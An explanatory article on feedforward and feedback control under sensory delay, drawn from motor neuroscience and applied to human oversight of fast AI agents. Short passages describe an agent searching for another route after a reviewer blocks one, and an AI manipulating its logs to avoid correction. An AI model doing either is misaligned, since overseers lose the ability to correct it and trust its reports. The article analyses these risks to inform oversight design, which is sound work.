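# Feedforward and feedback control under sensory delay, and how much human oversight can correct a fast AI agent

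## What are feedforward and feedback control, and how do they apply to overseeing an AI agent?

Feedforward and feedback control are two ways of steering a system toward a goal. In feedforward control, the controller fixes its commands in advance and carries them out without waiting to sense their results. In feedback control, it computes its commands during the action from the results it senses. Engineers use these ideas to design machines, and neuroscientists use them to explain how people and animals move. Some AI safety researchers now apply them to human supervision of AI systems, which often act faster than a person can check.

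A person holding a glass of water uses both feedforward and feedback control. The glass stays in place as long as the load on the fingertips is no greater than the grip force times the coefficient of static friction between skin and glass. People use feedforward control to set their grip before they lift. *Neurophysiology of slip sensation and grip reaction* (Zangrandi, D’Alonzo and colleagues, 2021) explains that they judge the force from earlier lifts and from how heavy and slippery the object looks, and that they grip 10 to 40 percent harder than the minimum needed. They also use feedforward control when they tighten their grip ahead of a change they can foresee, such as someone pouring water into the glass.

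Now suppose condensation makes the glass more slippery than it looked. The outer part of each fingertip's contact area begins to slide while the center still holds. Receptors in the skin respond to these small local slips, and the grip tightens. *Grip force control under sudden change of friction* reports that people gripped harder after a sudden drop in friction, even though the object had not measurably moved. They did not change their grip in the eight seconds after a sudden rise in friction.

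The tightening is feedback control, and it always comes a little late. If it comes too late, the whole glass starts to slide, friction falls to its lower dynamic value, and the glass accelerates. In free fall it would drop about 1 cm in 50 milliseconds and about 5 cm in 100, so doubling the delay roughly quadruples the distance. The prepared grip leaves time for the correction, which deals with what the preparation missed. A much harder grip would make most corrections unnecessary, but it tires the hand and can break a champagne glass.

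### The basic terms

The plant is whatever the controller acts on, here the arm, the hand and the glass. Its state is the set of quantities that, together with future inputs, determine what it does next, such as the position and speed of the glass and the force of the grip. A disturbance is a change in the state that the controller did not cause and could not predict. The delay, written τ in seconds or d in steps, is the time from an event until a correction for it takes effect. The gain is how strongly the controller responds to an error.

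A small example shows how gain and delay interact. Take a plant that simply keeps whatever error it has until a command changes it:

x(t + 1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

Here x is the error, u is the command, and w is the disturbance. A feedforward controller takes u from a schedule it computed before the start. A feedback controller sets u(t) = −k·x(t − d), where k is the gain and d is the delay.

Suppose one disturbance creates an error of 1 and no others follow. With no delay, a gain of 1 removes the error in a single step. With one step of delay, the same gain produces errors of 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, repeating indefinitely, because the controller keeps correcting an error that is no longer there. With the same delay, a gain above 1 makes the swings grow, while a gain of one quarter produces errors of 1, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.31, which fade slowly without overshooting.

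In animals too, a longer delay usually forces a lower gain, which makes responses weaker and slower, according to *Effects of sensorimotor delays and muscle force capacity limits* (Mohamed Thangal, More and colleagues, 2026). If the delay grows too large, feedback destabilizes the body. A controller can reduce these effects with a forward model, an internal model that predicts the state its commands will produce.

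### How late human corrections are

The human body has several corrective responses with different delays. The figures below for the reflexes and the voluntary reaction come from *Long-latency reflexes account for limb biomechanics through several supraspinal pathways* (Kurtzer, 2015), which reviews what happens after something suddenly displaces the arm. The figure for the visual response comes from *State Estimation for Early Feedback Responses in Reaching* (Oostwoud Wijdenes and Medendorp, 2017), a review of reaching movements.

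| Response | Approximate delay | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Spinal (short-latency) reflex | 20–45 ms | Resists the stretch of a muscle, whatever the person intends |
| Long-latency reflex | 50–100 ms | Allows for the mechanics of the whole arm and partly for the person's intention |
| Visual correction of a reach | 100–150 ms | Adjusts to the task and the stage of the movement |
| Voluntary reaction | 100 ms at the earliest, with a wide spread | Links almost any signal to almost any movement |

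The slower responses are more flexible. In one experiment that Kurtzer describes, a robot pushed on either the shoulder or the elbow, with forces that bent the shoulder by the same amount. The spinal reflex in a shoulder muscle was identical in both cases, but the long-latency reflex was larger when the push was to the shoulder, where the correction was needed.

These numbers depend on what the experimenter times. The reflex figures measure the delay before the first muscle activity. Force and movement follow, so the full delay is somewhat longer. *Feedback and feedforward control are differentially delayed in cerebellar ataxia* reports a visual delay of 123 ms in healthy people, within the 110 to 160 ms range from earlier work. When the target of a reach moved, participants in *Investigating the Speed and Accuracy of Human Movement Corrections* took about 128 ms to correct if they felt the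 shift and about 211 ms if they saw it. Oostwoud Wijdenes and Medendorp report that corrections relying on the inner ear's balance organs take 176 to 240 ms.

### From a hand to an overseer

An AI agent is a system, today usually built on a large language model, that carries out many steps of a task without a person directing each one. It may search the web, run programs, edit files or send messages. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) define human oversight as the mechanisms people use to monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. They add that agents produce intermediate actions and outputs faster than users can meaningfully review them.

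That definition covers two activities that *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates. In the paper's terms, control happens before or during operation and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens after the fact, or through management and policy, and often works by detecting failures, repairing them or giving people reasons to avoid them. For example, a sandbox that restricts which files an agent can reach is control, and an audit of last month's logs is oversight.

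Oversight and control can overlap. In what Manheim and Homewood call "active oversight", a person watches a system in real time and controls it by stepping in when something goes wrong. They say explicitly that this fails for some systems. A car's fuel injection, for example, runs too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers set its limits beforehand and enforce them in software.

An oversight loop runs from an agent's action to its detection, then to a person's decision and a correction. It has counterparts to the parts of the grip example.

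| Control term | Holding a glass | Overseeing an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | Arm, hand and glass | The agent and the systems it touches |
| State | Positions, speeds, grip force | Files, accounts, running processes, the agent's memory and current plan |
| Sensors | Receptors in skin and muscle, eyes | Logs and alerts |
| Controller | Nervous system | The reviewer |
| Commands | Muscle activation | Block, pause, edit, undo |
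| Disturbance | Sudden loss of friction | A tool failure, or an action the reviewer could not foresee |
| Delay | Tens to hundreds of milliseconds | Time from the agent's action to the moment a correction takes effect |

The comparison with a hand is an inference, but safety engineers already describe AI oversight much as the right-hand column does. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, use a hazard analysis method that treats an organization and its machines as a set of control loops. In their model, sensors and actuators connect a human controller to a process containing an AI. The actuators include a changed system prompt (the standing instructions to a model), new safeguards on the model's interface, and emergency shutdown. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, likewise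 argue that a working control loop needs sensing, decision-making and intervention.

Removing an agent's access to the payment system before it starts is a form of feedforward control, because the restriction needs no later sensing. An automatic filter that inspects each action and blocks some of them is feedback control with a very short delay. Although a person wrote its rule in advance, the filter responds to what the agent does.

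High gain combined with old information can also cause trouble when people oversee an agent. A reviewer who reads an hour-old log and reverts a change that the agent has since fixed may restore the original fault.

### Where the comparison strains

Unlike an arm, an AI agent has goals of its own and is itself a controller. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) models an agent inside a feedback loop and ranks agents on five levels by what they can change while running. An agent at the lowest level follows a fixed rule. At higher levels it adapts its parameters, switches strategies and rearranges its own workflow, and at the top level it revises its objectives. The model treats messages from people as one input among several, alongside the agent's observations, memory and tool results.

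An overseer's correction may therefore prompt the agent to make a new plan. If a reviewer blocks one route to a file, the agent may look for another. The spinal cord also runs its own control loop beneath the brain, but a stretch reflex does not search for a way around the brain's commands.

An overseer has an advantage over someone controlling an arm, because a person can often pause an agent to think but can't halt a falling arm in midair. The agent adds no new errors during the pause, but the rest of the plant may keep changing. Pausing the agent doesn't reverse a payment it has already sent or stop other programs from using a file it has corrupted. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cautions that kill switches and rollbacks might not be effective against agents, and that effective oversight may be impossible where their actions are consequential and irreversible.

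An agent may also react to being watched. Barrett and colleagues consider an AI that has its own model of the human controller and manipulates the information it passes back to avoid correction. Chin and colleagues note that Meta's 2026 safety policy lists awareness of evaluations and of monitors among the capabilities that could enable a loss of control. Such manipulation weakens the analogy more than the other two differences do. Noise in a nerve does not depend on which errors the brain is trying to correct, and standard methods for estimating a state from noisy signals rely on that independence. If an agent shapes its logs to suit the reviewer, they will be least reliable about the errors the reviewer most needs to see.

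### The case for formal control theory

The closest existing proposal is *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025), a position paper. It argues that formal optimal control theory should be central to alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Optimal control theory looks for the commands that achieve a goal while minimizing a defined penalty. According to Perrier, much current alignment work consists of observations about particular models, without the mathematics that would let researchers compare techniques or generalize from them, and the field lacks a shared account of where in an AI system each safeguard acts and how the safeguards affect one another.

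The more specific complaints are about the limits of today's methods. Red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior, gives evidence of safety under the conditions tested but can't prove safety under others. Developers struggle to write objectives that capture what people want, and models exploit the loopholes. Models behave unexpectedly on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers who study a model's internals still need ways to turn their findings into interventions with predictable effects, and deception remains hard to analyze. Human oversight is also a bottleneck, and Perrier proposes using estimation and adaptive control to get more out of limited supervision.

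The paper organizes all this in an "Alignment Control Stack" of ten layers, which runs from physical hardware through training and behavior up to society. A toy example links two of the layers. The state is w, the list of numerical weights that training adjusts, and the output y is a single score, such as a measure of toxicity:

w(t + 1) = w(t) − u(t) + noise
y(t) = c·w(t) + noise

Each training update u is a command, and c describes how the score depends on the weights. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden state from noisy measurements, estimates w from the score. A feedback rule then chooses the next update. Perrier presents the filter and the rule as jointly optimal for this linear model with Gaussian noise.

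Perrier anticipates two objections. The first is that real models have billions of parameters and are strongly nonlinear. Perrier replies that stochastic and robust control were made for uncertain systems, and that even an approximate model can yield useful bounds. The second is that any precisely stated objective invites gaming. Perrier replies that every optimization method has this problem, and that control theory at least has tools for adversarial conditions.

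The toy example does not settle the first objection, and in one respect it strengthens that objection. One score gives information about only one direction in the space of weights. Training noise generally accumulates in the other directions, which the filter cannot measure, so the estimate of the full state gets worse with time. The equations also contain no delay, and the plant is a model in training, not an agent at work. Eslami and Yu include delay, and derive stability conditions that limit how late the agent's decisions are, how fast it adapts and how often it switches strategy. But their agent controls a physical system, and they do not model a person trying to correct it.

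Applying the theory to a human overseer requires two assumptions. The first is that the overseer knows the plant model, and so can roughly estimate the current state of the agent and its surroundings from an old observation and the inputs since then. Manheim and Homewood trace this requirement to early control theory, in which controllability "relies on a known system and sufficient feedback". Barrett and colleagues give a reason to doubt that people can meet it: a controller too slow to react has to act on predictions, and a person's predictions of a fast and complex AI may be poor.

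The other assumption is that the delay is bounded, meaning every correction takes effect within a fixed time τ. In the body, nerve length and signal speed keep a reflex's delay within narrow limits. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) points out that the time to review and fix a problem can lengthen as flags pile up, so human review has no guaranteed limit on its delay.

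## How does optimal feedback control combine a plan with late and noisy sensing?

Optimal feedback control is the theory that movement follows the feedback rule that minimizes a weighted sum of expected error and effort, given noise and delay. Todorov and Jordan proposed it as a general account of coordination in *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination* (2002). They wanted to explain why people reliably achieve the same goal with movements that rarely repeat in detail.

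In earlier theories, a planning stage chose one trajectory, and a simpler mechanism then pushed the limb back toward it after every deviation. In optimal feedback control, planning produces a rule instead of a fixed trajectory. The rule turns the latest estimate of the state into the next command, whether or not the movement goes as expected.

### The linear-quadratic-Gaussian model

The rule is easiest to compute in the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) model. The name lists the assumptions: the state changes linearly, the cost adds up squares, and the noise follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution. With a sensor delay of d steps, the model is:

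x(t + 1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + w(t)

y(t) = H·x(t − d) + v(t)

cost = the sum over all steps of x(t)ᵀ·Q·x(t) + u(t)ᵀ·R·u(t)

The examples in the table come from Todorov's (2005) model of a 10 cm reach, in *Stochastic Optimal Control and Estimation Methods Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the reaching model |
|---|---|---|
| x(t) | State at step t | Position, velocity and force of the hand, a variable for the muscle's gradual response, and the target's position |
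| u(t) | Command | Muscle activation |
| y(t) | Sensor reading available when the controller chooses u(t) | Noisy position, velocity and force |
| A | How the state changes in one step without a command | A moving hand keeps moving |
| B | How a command changes the state | Activation gradually builds up force |
| H | Which parts of the state the sensors measure | Position, velocity and force only |
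| w(t), v(t) | Disturbance and sensor noise, both random with mean zero | Noise in the muscles and the senses |
| Q | How much each kind of error counts | Missing the target, or failing to stop there |
| R | How much effort counts | A small penalty on squared commands |

The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, so each term of the cost is a single number, a weighted sum of squares. The optimal controller minimizes the expected total.

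The model assumes that the controller has the correct A, B and H, and that the delay never changes.

### One cycle of estimating and acting

In principle the best command could depend on the whole history of readings and commands. In the LQG model, an estimate of the current state, x̂(t), contains everything in that history that the controller needs. The optimal rule multiplies the estimate by a feedback gain L:

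u(t) = −L(t)·x̂(t)

Todorov's basic version has a delay of one step, because each reading arrives just after the command has gone out. The estimate then changes as follows:

x̂(t + 1) = A·x̂(t) + B·u(t) + K(t)·[y(t + 1) − H·x̂(t)]

A·x̂(t) + B·u(t) is the forward model's prediction of the next state. The bracketed term is the difference between the new reading, which describes the state one step ago, and the reading the old estimate implied. The Kalman gain K determines how far that difference shifts the estimate.

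Two pairs of equations give the gains. W and V are the variances of w and v, or their covariance matrices when there are several variables.

L(t) = (R + Bᵀ·S(t + 1)·B)⁻¹·Bᵀ·S(t + 1)·A

S(t) = Q + Aᵀ·S(t + 1)·(A − B·L(t))

K(t) = A·Σ(t)·Hᵀ·(H·Σ(t)·Hᵀ + V)⁻¹

Σ(t + 1) = W + (A − K(t)·H)·Σ(t)·Aᵀ

S measures how much a deviation now will add to the remaining cost, assuming optimal control from here on. Σ is the variance of the error in the estimate. L is calculated backward from the end of the movement, and K is calculated forward from the start. L and K are the planned part of the movement, since neither calculation uses any readings and both can finish before the movement begins.

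In the one-number plant from the earlier example, A, B and H all equal 1. If errors have weight Q = 1, effort has weight R = 2, and the variances are W = 1 and V = 2, then over a long movement S and Σ both settle at 2 and both gains at 0.5.

Suppose the controller estimates an error of 4. It sends a command of −2, and the forward model predicts an error of 2 at the next step. A late reading then measures the old error as 5, compared with the estimate of 4. With a Kalman gain of 0.5, the controller adds half of this difference to the prediction, which makes the new estimate 2.5. The next command is −1.25, and the cycle repeats.

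A noisier sensor lowers the Kalman gain. If V rises from 2 to 12, K falls from 0.5 to 0.25. As K approaches zero, the readings stop affecting the commands, and the controller is left with feedforward control, sending whatever commands its starting estimate and forward model imply. Todorov's algorithm can start with K set to zero, in which case its first pass finds the best commands to fix in advance.

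### How the model handles a longer delay

With a longer delay, the controller has to estimate the present from a reading several steps old. The standard method enlarges the state to include its own recent past. For a delay of two steps on the one-number plant, the enlarged state is

z(t) = [x(t), x(t − 1), x(t − 2)]

The new A updates the first entry as before and moves each older entry one place along. The new H picks out the last entry. This treats the late sensor as an immediate sensor of that entry, so the equations for L and K apply without further changes. Todorov and Jordan used steps of 10 ms and stored enough past sensor values to give a delay of 50 ms.

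On the one-number plant the result is simple. The best estimate of the present is the best estimate of the old state plus every command sent since:

x̂(t) = x̂(t − d) + u(t − d) + … + u(t − 1)

In the earlier example, a single error of 1 led to endless oscillation when the gain was 1 and the delay was one step. A controller with a forward model avoids this. At step 1 it receives the reading of 1 from step 0. It has sent no command since then, so it estimates the present error as 1 and sends −1. At step 2 it receives another reading of 1, from step 1. It adds the −1 it has already sent, estimates the present error as 0 and sends nothing. The errors from step 0 onward are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0.

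Prediction lets the controller use its full gain without overshooting. It cannot remove the error in the second step, because no information about the disturbance has arrived by then. Such errors make up the error floor, the subject of a later section.

In *Optimal Estimation with Sensor Delay*, Cao, Cowan and Freudenberg (2022) analyzed the same problem in continuous time. They proved that the optimal way to balance disturbances against sensor noise does not depend on the delay. An engineer can therefore design that part of the estimator as if the sensor had no delay, then add the prediction. They also found that a good estimator makes the delay harder to detect by comparing measured signals with commands, which complicates experiments that try to infer an animal's delay from its behavior.

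### The Smith predictor

Engineers had a simpler device for the same job long before neuroscientists took it up. O. J. M. Smith described it in 1957. A Smith predictor runs a simulation of the plant beside the real one and sends both the same commands. Where ŷ is the simulated output and y(t) is the late measurement, the controller acts on

ŷ(t) + [y(t) − ŷ(t − d)]

The simulated output ŷ(t) is available immediately. The bracket compares the late measurement with an equally late copy of the simulation, so it contains only the simulation's prediction error. With a perfect model and no disturbances, the bracket is zero, and an engineer can design the controller as though there were no delay.

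The Smith predictor fails on most unstable plants, those in which an uncorrected error grows. Suppose an error grows by a factor of 1.5 each step and the delay is two steps. A discrepancy of 1 in the old measurement has become 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, but the Smith predictor adds only 1 to its prediction. It never uses measurements to correct its simulation, so the discrepancy keeps growing and the shortfall grows with it. An LQG estimator avoids this because it corrects its state estimate with each reading and uses A to project the correction forward to the present.

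Some neuroscientists have proposed that the cerebellum, which coordinates movement, works like a Smith predictor during reaching. Cao and colleagues point out that the same proposal can't explain the cerebellum's role in standing, because an upright body is unstable and a Smith predictor can't stabilize an unstable system. For reaching, they showed that a small change to the optimal estimator produces something very close to a Smith predictor, and they doubt that experiments could distinguish the two.

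### When a late controller must have a forward model

A forward model clearly helps. In *Delayed Feedback Control Requires an Internal Forward Model*, Volkinshtein and Meir (2009) proved that under certain conditions a controller cannot do equally well without one.

Under their broad definition, a controller has a forward model if its memory and the delayed observation together determine the plant's exact current state. The memory can be a record of recent commands.

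The proof is easiest to follow in their simplest example. The plant is a single number x that drifts toward zero, and the command u can take any value from −1 to 1. The task is to reach a target between −1 and 1 as fast as possible. The best command is always full force toward the target, which is +1 if the target is above x and −1 if it is below.

Suppose a controller performs every such task perfectly but has no forward model. Then there must be two different states, s₁ and s₂, in which its memory and its delayed observation are identical. Let s₁ be the lower one, and set a new target halfway between them. The right command is +1 from s₁ and −1 from s₂. The controller has the same information in both states, so it must send the same command in both. That command must be wrong in one of them, which contradicts the assumption that the controller performs every task perfectly.

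The general theorem assumes that the plant has no randomness and that the controller carries out every possible sequence of tasks exactly. It also assumes that, for any two states, some task requires a different first command in each. The theorem needs this last condition because a controller with too few tasks may not have to track the state. In the same example with only −1 and 1 as targets, the controller can push at full force toward whichever one it is given, without any estimate of x.

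Volkinshtein and Meir also give the example of a model in which the hand moves as smoothly as possible. If every movement must take the same time, infinitely many pairs of states require the same first command, and the proof fails. If the task can also specify the duration, any two states require the same first command for at most two durations, and the proof works. They present their conditions as sufficient and suspect that weaker ones would also work.

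The theorem shows that a controller needs some way to work out the present state if it must respond precisely to varied demands using old observations. It does not imply that the brain contains a separate part that simulates the arm. The theorem also does not strictly apply to real bodies, because they are noisy and never perform a task exactly. Volkinshtein and Meir expect an approximate version to hold for approximate performance, but they leave the noisy case to future work.

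### Noise that grows with the command

In the standard LQG model, the noise is equally large whatever the controller does. But experiments have found that the standard deviation of muscle force rises in proportion to its average. Todorov therefore adds noise that grows in proportion to the command u(t). It has the form C·u(t)·ε(t), where C is a fixed matrix and ε(t) is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1.

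In the standard model, L does not depend on the noise and K does not depend on the cost, so they can be calculated separately. Once commands create noise, the two calculations are linked, because the best commands depend on how well the controller can estimate the state, and the quality of the estimate depends on the commands. Todorov's algorithm holds K fixed while it finds the best L, then holds L fixed while it finds the best K, and repeats until neither changes. Each step lowers the expected cost, so the process must settle. In the simulations it always settled quickly on the same answer.

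Todorov applied this to the 10 cm reach, with a 1 kg hand and durations of 0.25 to 0.35 seconds. The simulated hand sped up and slowed down smoothly, as real hands do. Earlier models had produced this pattern by penalizing jerky movement, but Todorov's model penalized only inaccuracy, failure to stop and effort. Slower movements also ended more accurately, as is well known in people. When Todorov replaced the command-dependent noise with constant noise of the same average size, slower movements became less accurate.

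Noise can also arise inside the estimator. Without it, the model implies that someone who looks at an object out of the corner of their eye for long enough will know exactly where it is. In experiments, the error in people's estimates soon stops shrinking, and it remains larger for objects farther from where they are looking. Adding noise directly to the estimate x̂, along with sensor noise that grows with that distance, reproduces both effects.

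### The minimal intervention principle

Large commands require effort and add noise, so an optimal controller corrects only deviations that affect the goal. Todorov and Jordan derive this from optimal feedback control theory in *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*.

Suppose two actuators must produce outputs that sum to 10. The plan was 5 and 5, but they now stand at 4 and 7. The sum is 11, which is 1 too high. There are two obvious corrections:

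| Correction | Change to each actuator | Result | Squared effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix only the sum | −0.5 and −0.5 | 3.5 and 6.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 |
| Restore the plan | +1 and −2 | 5 and 5 | 1 + 4 = 5 |

Both corrections bring the sum to 10, but restoring the plan takes ten times the squared effort. Its change of +1 and −2 combines a change of −0.5 and −0.5, which fixes the sum, with a change of +1.5 and −1.5, which does not affect the sum but accounts for 4.5 of the 5 units of effort.

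Following the plan exactly is even more wasteful when noise grows with the command, because it also makes the outcome less accurate. Suppose each actuator's noise has a standard deviation of 20 percent of its command, and that the two noises are independent. Restoring the plan then adds a variance of 0.04 × 5 = 0.2 to the sum, while fixing only the sum adds 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02.

To derive the best correction in general, let e be the error in the sum, r the weight on effort, and σ the ratio of noise to command, which was 0.2 above. The expected cost of a single correction is

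(e + u₁ + u₂)² + (r + σ²)·(u₁² + u₂²)

Setting the derivatives to zero gives

u₁ = u₂ = −e / (2 + r + σ²)

Both commands depend only on the error in the sum, so the controller never corrects a difference between the actuators. When r and σ are small, each command is close to −0.5 for an error of 1, as in the table. In the formula, noise also acts like an additional effort penalty. In Todorov and Jordan's fuller simulations, however, noise made corrections selective, and raising the effort penalty alone weakened the effect.

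Todorov and Jordan's general argument uses the cost-to-go, the total expected cost from the present state onward if the controller acts optimally. The optimal command pushes the state in directions that reduce this quantity. If a small deviation leaves the cost-to-go unchanged, the controller does not correct it. If a deviation lowers the cost-to-go, the controller amplifies it. Todorov and Jordan also generated 100 random LQG problems and found that corrections were larger for deviations that raised the expected cost more.

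The same reasoning explains why following a fixed trajectory is usually wasteful. A trajectory adds a term to the cost function for each moment the hand is supposed to be in a particular place. Todorov and Jordan proved that shifting weight from the original goal to other terms generally worsens performance on that goal.

Applied to oversight, the principle suggests that a reviewer should let an agent take an unexpected route to a good result. But the principle depends on a cost function that includes everything that matters. If the reviewer measures only whether a program passes its tests, they would not correct an agent that deleted a backup.

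### What Todorov and Jordan predicted and found

If the nervous system ignores harmless deviations, they should accumulate. Movements should therefore vary most in the ways that don't affect the task.

Todorov and Jordan first showed this in simulations of two hands, each a 1 kg mass moving along a line, with a sensory delay of 50 ms. In one task, the hands started 20 cm apart and had to stop at the same place, which could be anywhere. They always stopped close together, but the meeting place varied widely from trial to trial. In another task, the hands started together, and the midpoint between them had to end at zero. The midpoint varied little, but the distance between the hands varied a lot. The hands were the same in both tasks, so the difference came from the goal.

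They tested a similar prediction on people, who moved one hand through a series of 5 targets in one condition and 21 in the other. The 21 targets left much less freedom between them. The theory predicts that with few targets, the paths should spread out between targets and come together at each one. The measured paths showed this pattern, and the pattern was weaker with 21 targets. The model also predicted that in the 5-target condition the hand would pass the three intermediate targets at 460, 750 and 1,050 ms. The measured averages were about 400, 720 and 1,040 ms.

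People moved somewhat faster with 5 targets, and faster movements are noisier, so speed might have explained the difference. To check, Todorov and Jordan built a controller for each condition that followed people's average path at their average speed. The faster controller was more variable along the whole path, but its variability did not rise and fall between targets as people's did, so following a fixed trajectory could not explain the result.

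They found the same effect when they reanalyzed an older experiment in which eight people either moved through six targets or traced smooth curves. To measure how much the variability rose and fell along the path, they divided the difference between the largest and smallest variance by the mean, which gave 2.10 for the targets and 1.43 for the curves. This comparison is weaker because the curves did not match the paths between the targets. Variability also changed considerably along the traced curves, so the freedom between targets can explain only part of the pattern.

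### Criticisms of the theory

The main criticisms of the theory are about how well it describes brains. They don't affect the mathematics of what the best possible controller could do with late information, which matters most for oversight.

One criticism is that a researcher can find a cost function to fit almost any behavior. Friston, Adams and Montague (2012) object in *What is value* that optimal control's use of a value function to explain behavior is somewhat circular, because what people value is inferred from what they do. They propose to explain behavior instead by the evidence a person gathers for an internal model of the world.

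The one-number plant shows how serious this can be. With the weight on error fixed at 1, a steady feedback gain of L is optimal when the weight on effort is

R = (1 − L) / L²

The theory fits a person who corrects half of each error if R = 2, and one who corrects a quarter if R = 12. Every gain above 0 and up to 1 is optimal for some weight R, so measuring one gain barely tests the theory.

A fair test must fix the objective function in one situation and predict behavior in another. Todorov and Jordan partly did this. They set the noise levels to match the overall variability in their experiments, so the model did not predict the amount of variability. But they used the same noise levels and effort penalty for both target conditions and took the goal from the instructions, so the predicted change in where the variability occurred did not come from refitting the model.

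The theory's predictions are much less definite in other cases. In one experiment by other researchers, a distorted display made straight reaches look curved, and people changed their movements to compensate, but only by about 25 percent. A cost function that depends only on the endpoint seems to predict no change. Todorov and Jordan reply that the prediction depends on whether the nervous system attributes the distortion to its vision or to its arm, and that equally plausible assumptions lead to different predictions. If they are right, the experiment could not have refuted the theory.

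The other main criticism is that the brain may settle for habits that work well enough. A person could learn a workable pattern by trial and error and keep it even when a better one exists. Loeb (2012), in *Optimal isn't good enough*, accepts that optimality seems to fit the competitive drive of evolution. Loeb also sees why it appeals to engineers, who can use it to choose among the many movements that would achieve the same goal, but neither point shows that brains find the optimum.

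Supporters answer that evolution and practice keep improving performance, so the optimum is a sensible first approximation to skilled movement. This argument is more convincing for familiar movements than for new ones. The two views lead to different predictions when the body changes. If one muscle weakens, a person who optimizes should shift work to other muscles, while a person who relies on habit should keep the old pattern and push harder.

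The optimal control problem is also hard to solve, even for a computer. Todorov acknowledges that real limbs are not linear, that people's cost functions are probably not quadratic, and that general methods become impractical with the hundred or so muscles an animal controls at once. If an experiment disagrees with the model, the cause may be the assumption of optimality, the chosen cost function or the approximations.

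Mathis and Schneider (2021), in *Motor control*, describe work in which researchers temporarily inactivated parts of the brain in macaques and compared the resulting movement errors with a model of optimal feedback control. They conclude that premotor and parietal areas of the cortex correspond to parts of that model. This supports the division into estimation and control, but a brain that relied on good-enough habits could have the same division.

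## What do animals and people do when sensing is late?

An animal that trips while running has a fraction of a second to reposition its leg. It can steer the leg using feedback, or use feedforward control, which carries out a prepared command without correcting it along the way. Mohamed Thangal and colleagues compared the two in computer models of mammals weighing from 1 gram to 10 tonnes. Feedforward responses were about four times faster than feedback responses in the smallest animals and about twice as fast in the largest.

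### Recovering from a trip or a push

In the swing task, a running animal has caught a front foot on something. The foreleg is a pendulum hanging from the shoulder, and the shoulder muscles must swing it from 15 degrees on one side of vertical to 15 degrees on the other and stop it there. In the posture task, a push sends a standing animal forward. The whole body is a single mass on top of a rigid leg, and the ankle muscles must stop the fall and return the body to upright.

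Neither controller can act until the news of the disturbance has passed through the nerves and the muscles have built up force. This takes 31 ms in a 1 kg animal and grows with body mass M in proportion to M^0.21. After that, the feedback controller sets the muscle torque from the delayed angle θ and the delayed speed θ̇:

torque(t) = Kp·[target − θ(t − τ)] − Kd·θ̇(t − τ)

The first term pulls the limb toward the target and the second brakes it. In the swing task, a constant torque also holds the leg against gravity at the end of the swing. Mohamed Thangal and colleagues searched for the gains Kp and Kd that brought the limb within 2 percent of its target soonest without overshooting. The controller has no forward model, so it treats old readings as if they were current.

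The feedforward controller applies full torque in one direction and then in the other, switching at the moment that makes the limb stop exactly on target. It needs sensing only to start the response.

This controller is an upper bound on performance because it has a perfect model of the body and the disturbance. If the leg's moment of inertia, its resistance to turning, were 10 percent higher than in the model, the same timed command would move the leg 27.3 degrees instead of 30, ignoring gravity. That 2.7-degree error is well outside the 0.6-degree tolerance that the feedback controller had to meet, and nothing would correct it.

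The table gives response times for three body sizes, calculated from the fitted scaling laws. The time available is the duration of a leg swing at top speed in the swing task, and the time to fall one leg length in the posture task.

| Body mass | Delay | Task | Feedforward | Feedback | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 g | 10 ms | Swing | 17 ms | 65 ms | 60 ms |
| 5 g | 10 ms | Posture | 21 ms | 75 ms | 67 ms |
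| 1 kg | 31 ms | Swing | 62 ms | 199 ms | 148 ms |
| 1 kg | 31 ms | Posture | 95 ms | 239 ms | 182 ms |
| 5 tonnes | 185 ms | Swing | 478 ms | 1,190 ms | 629 ms |
| 5 tonnes | 185 ms | Posture | 1,030 ms | 1,560 ms | 918 ms |

Across the full range of animal sizes, the ratio of feedback time to feedforward time fell from 4.1 to 2.3 in the swing task and from 3.8 to 1.3 in the posture task. At every size, feedback was too slow for the time available, whereas feedforward was too slow only for the largest animals in the posture task.

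Sensory delay usually set the speed of feedback control. In a simplified model with unlimited force, the best feedback controller took about seven times the delay to settle and used only a small, fixed amount of torque. Stronger muscles would have made no difference, because higher gains would have caused overshooting. The detailed models settled in 6.4 times the delay in the swing task and about 7.7 times in the posture task. The exception was the largest animals in the posture task, where muscle strength also limited feedback.

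The gap narrows with size because large animals have heavy limbs and proportionally weak muscles, which slow even a perfect command. Mohamed Thangal and Donelan (2020), in *Scaling of inertial delays in terrestrial mammals*, worked out the shortest time in which a torque T can turn a limb with moment of inertia I through an angle Δθ, ignoring gravity:

t = 2·√(I·Δθ / T)

Because of the square root, doubling the torque saves only about 30 percent of the time.

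### What the comparison leaves out

The factor of four depends partly on how the researchers set up the test. A feedforward movement takes longer when the limb has to move farther, while this kind of feedback takes about the same time for any distance. When Mohamed Thangal and colleagues enlarged the swing from 30 degrees to 180, feedforward times rose by 66 percent and feedback times fell by 6 percent. For a 1 kg animal, that reduces the ratio of feedback time to feedforward time from 3.2 to about 1.8. The result also depends on the definition of "settled", since requiring the limb to come within 1 percent of the target lengthened feedback times by 75 percent.

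The comparison also sets a perfect feedforward controller against a very simple feedback controller. Mohamed Thangal and colleagues acknowledge that feedback with a Smith predictor could produce the same full-force commands, but they assume that spinal circuits are too simple for this. Higher parts of the nervous system can do better. In experiments the paper cites, people on a robotic balance simulator learned to stand with up to 400 ms of delay added to the body's own 100 to 160 ms. The models therefore measure how much delay harms the performance of a controller that does not predict.

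An animal's body can also be ready for a disturbance before it arrives, so that it doesn't have to wait for a reflex. When something knocks a running cockroach sideways, its legs push back sooner than any reflex could act, because active muscle is springy and resists the movement immediately. People about to hop onto a surface of different stiffness adjust the stiffness of their legs beforehand.

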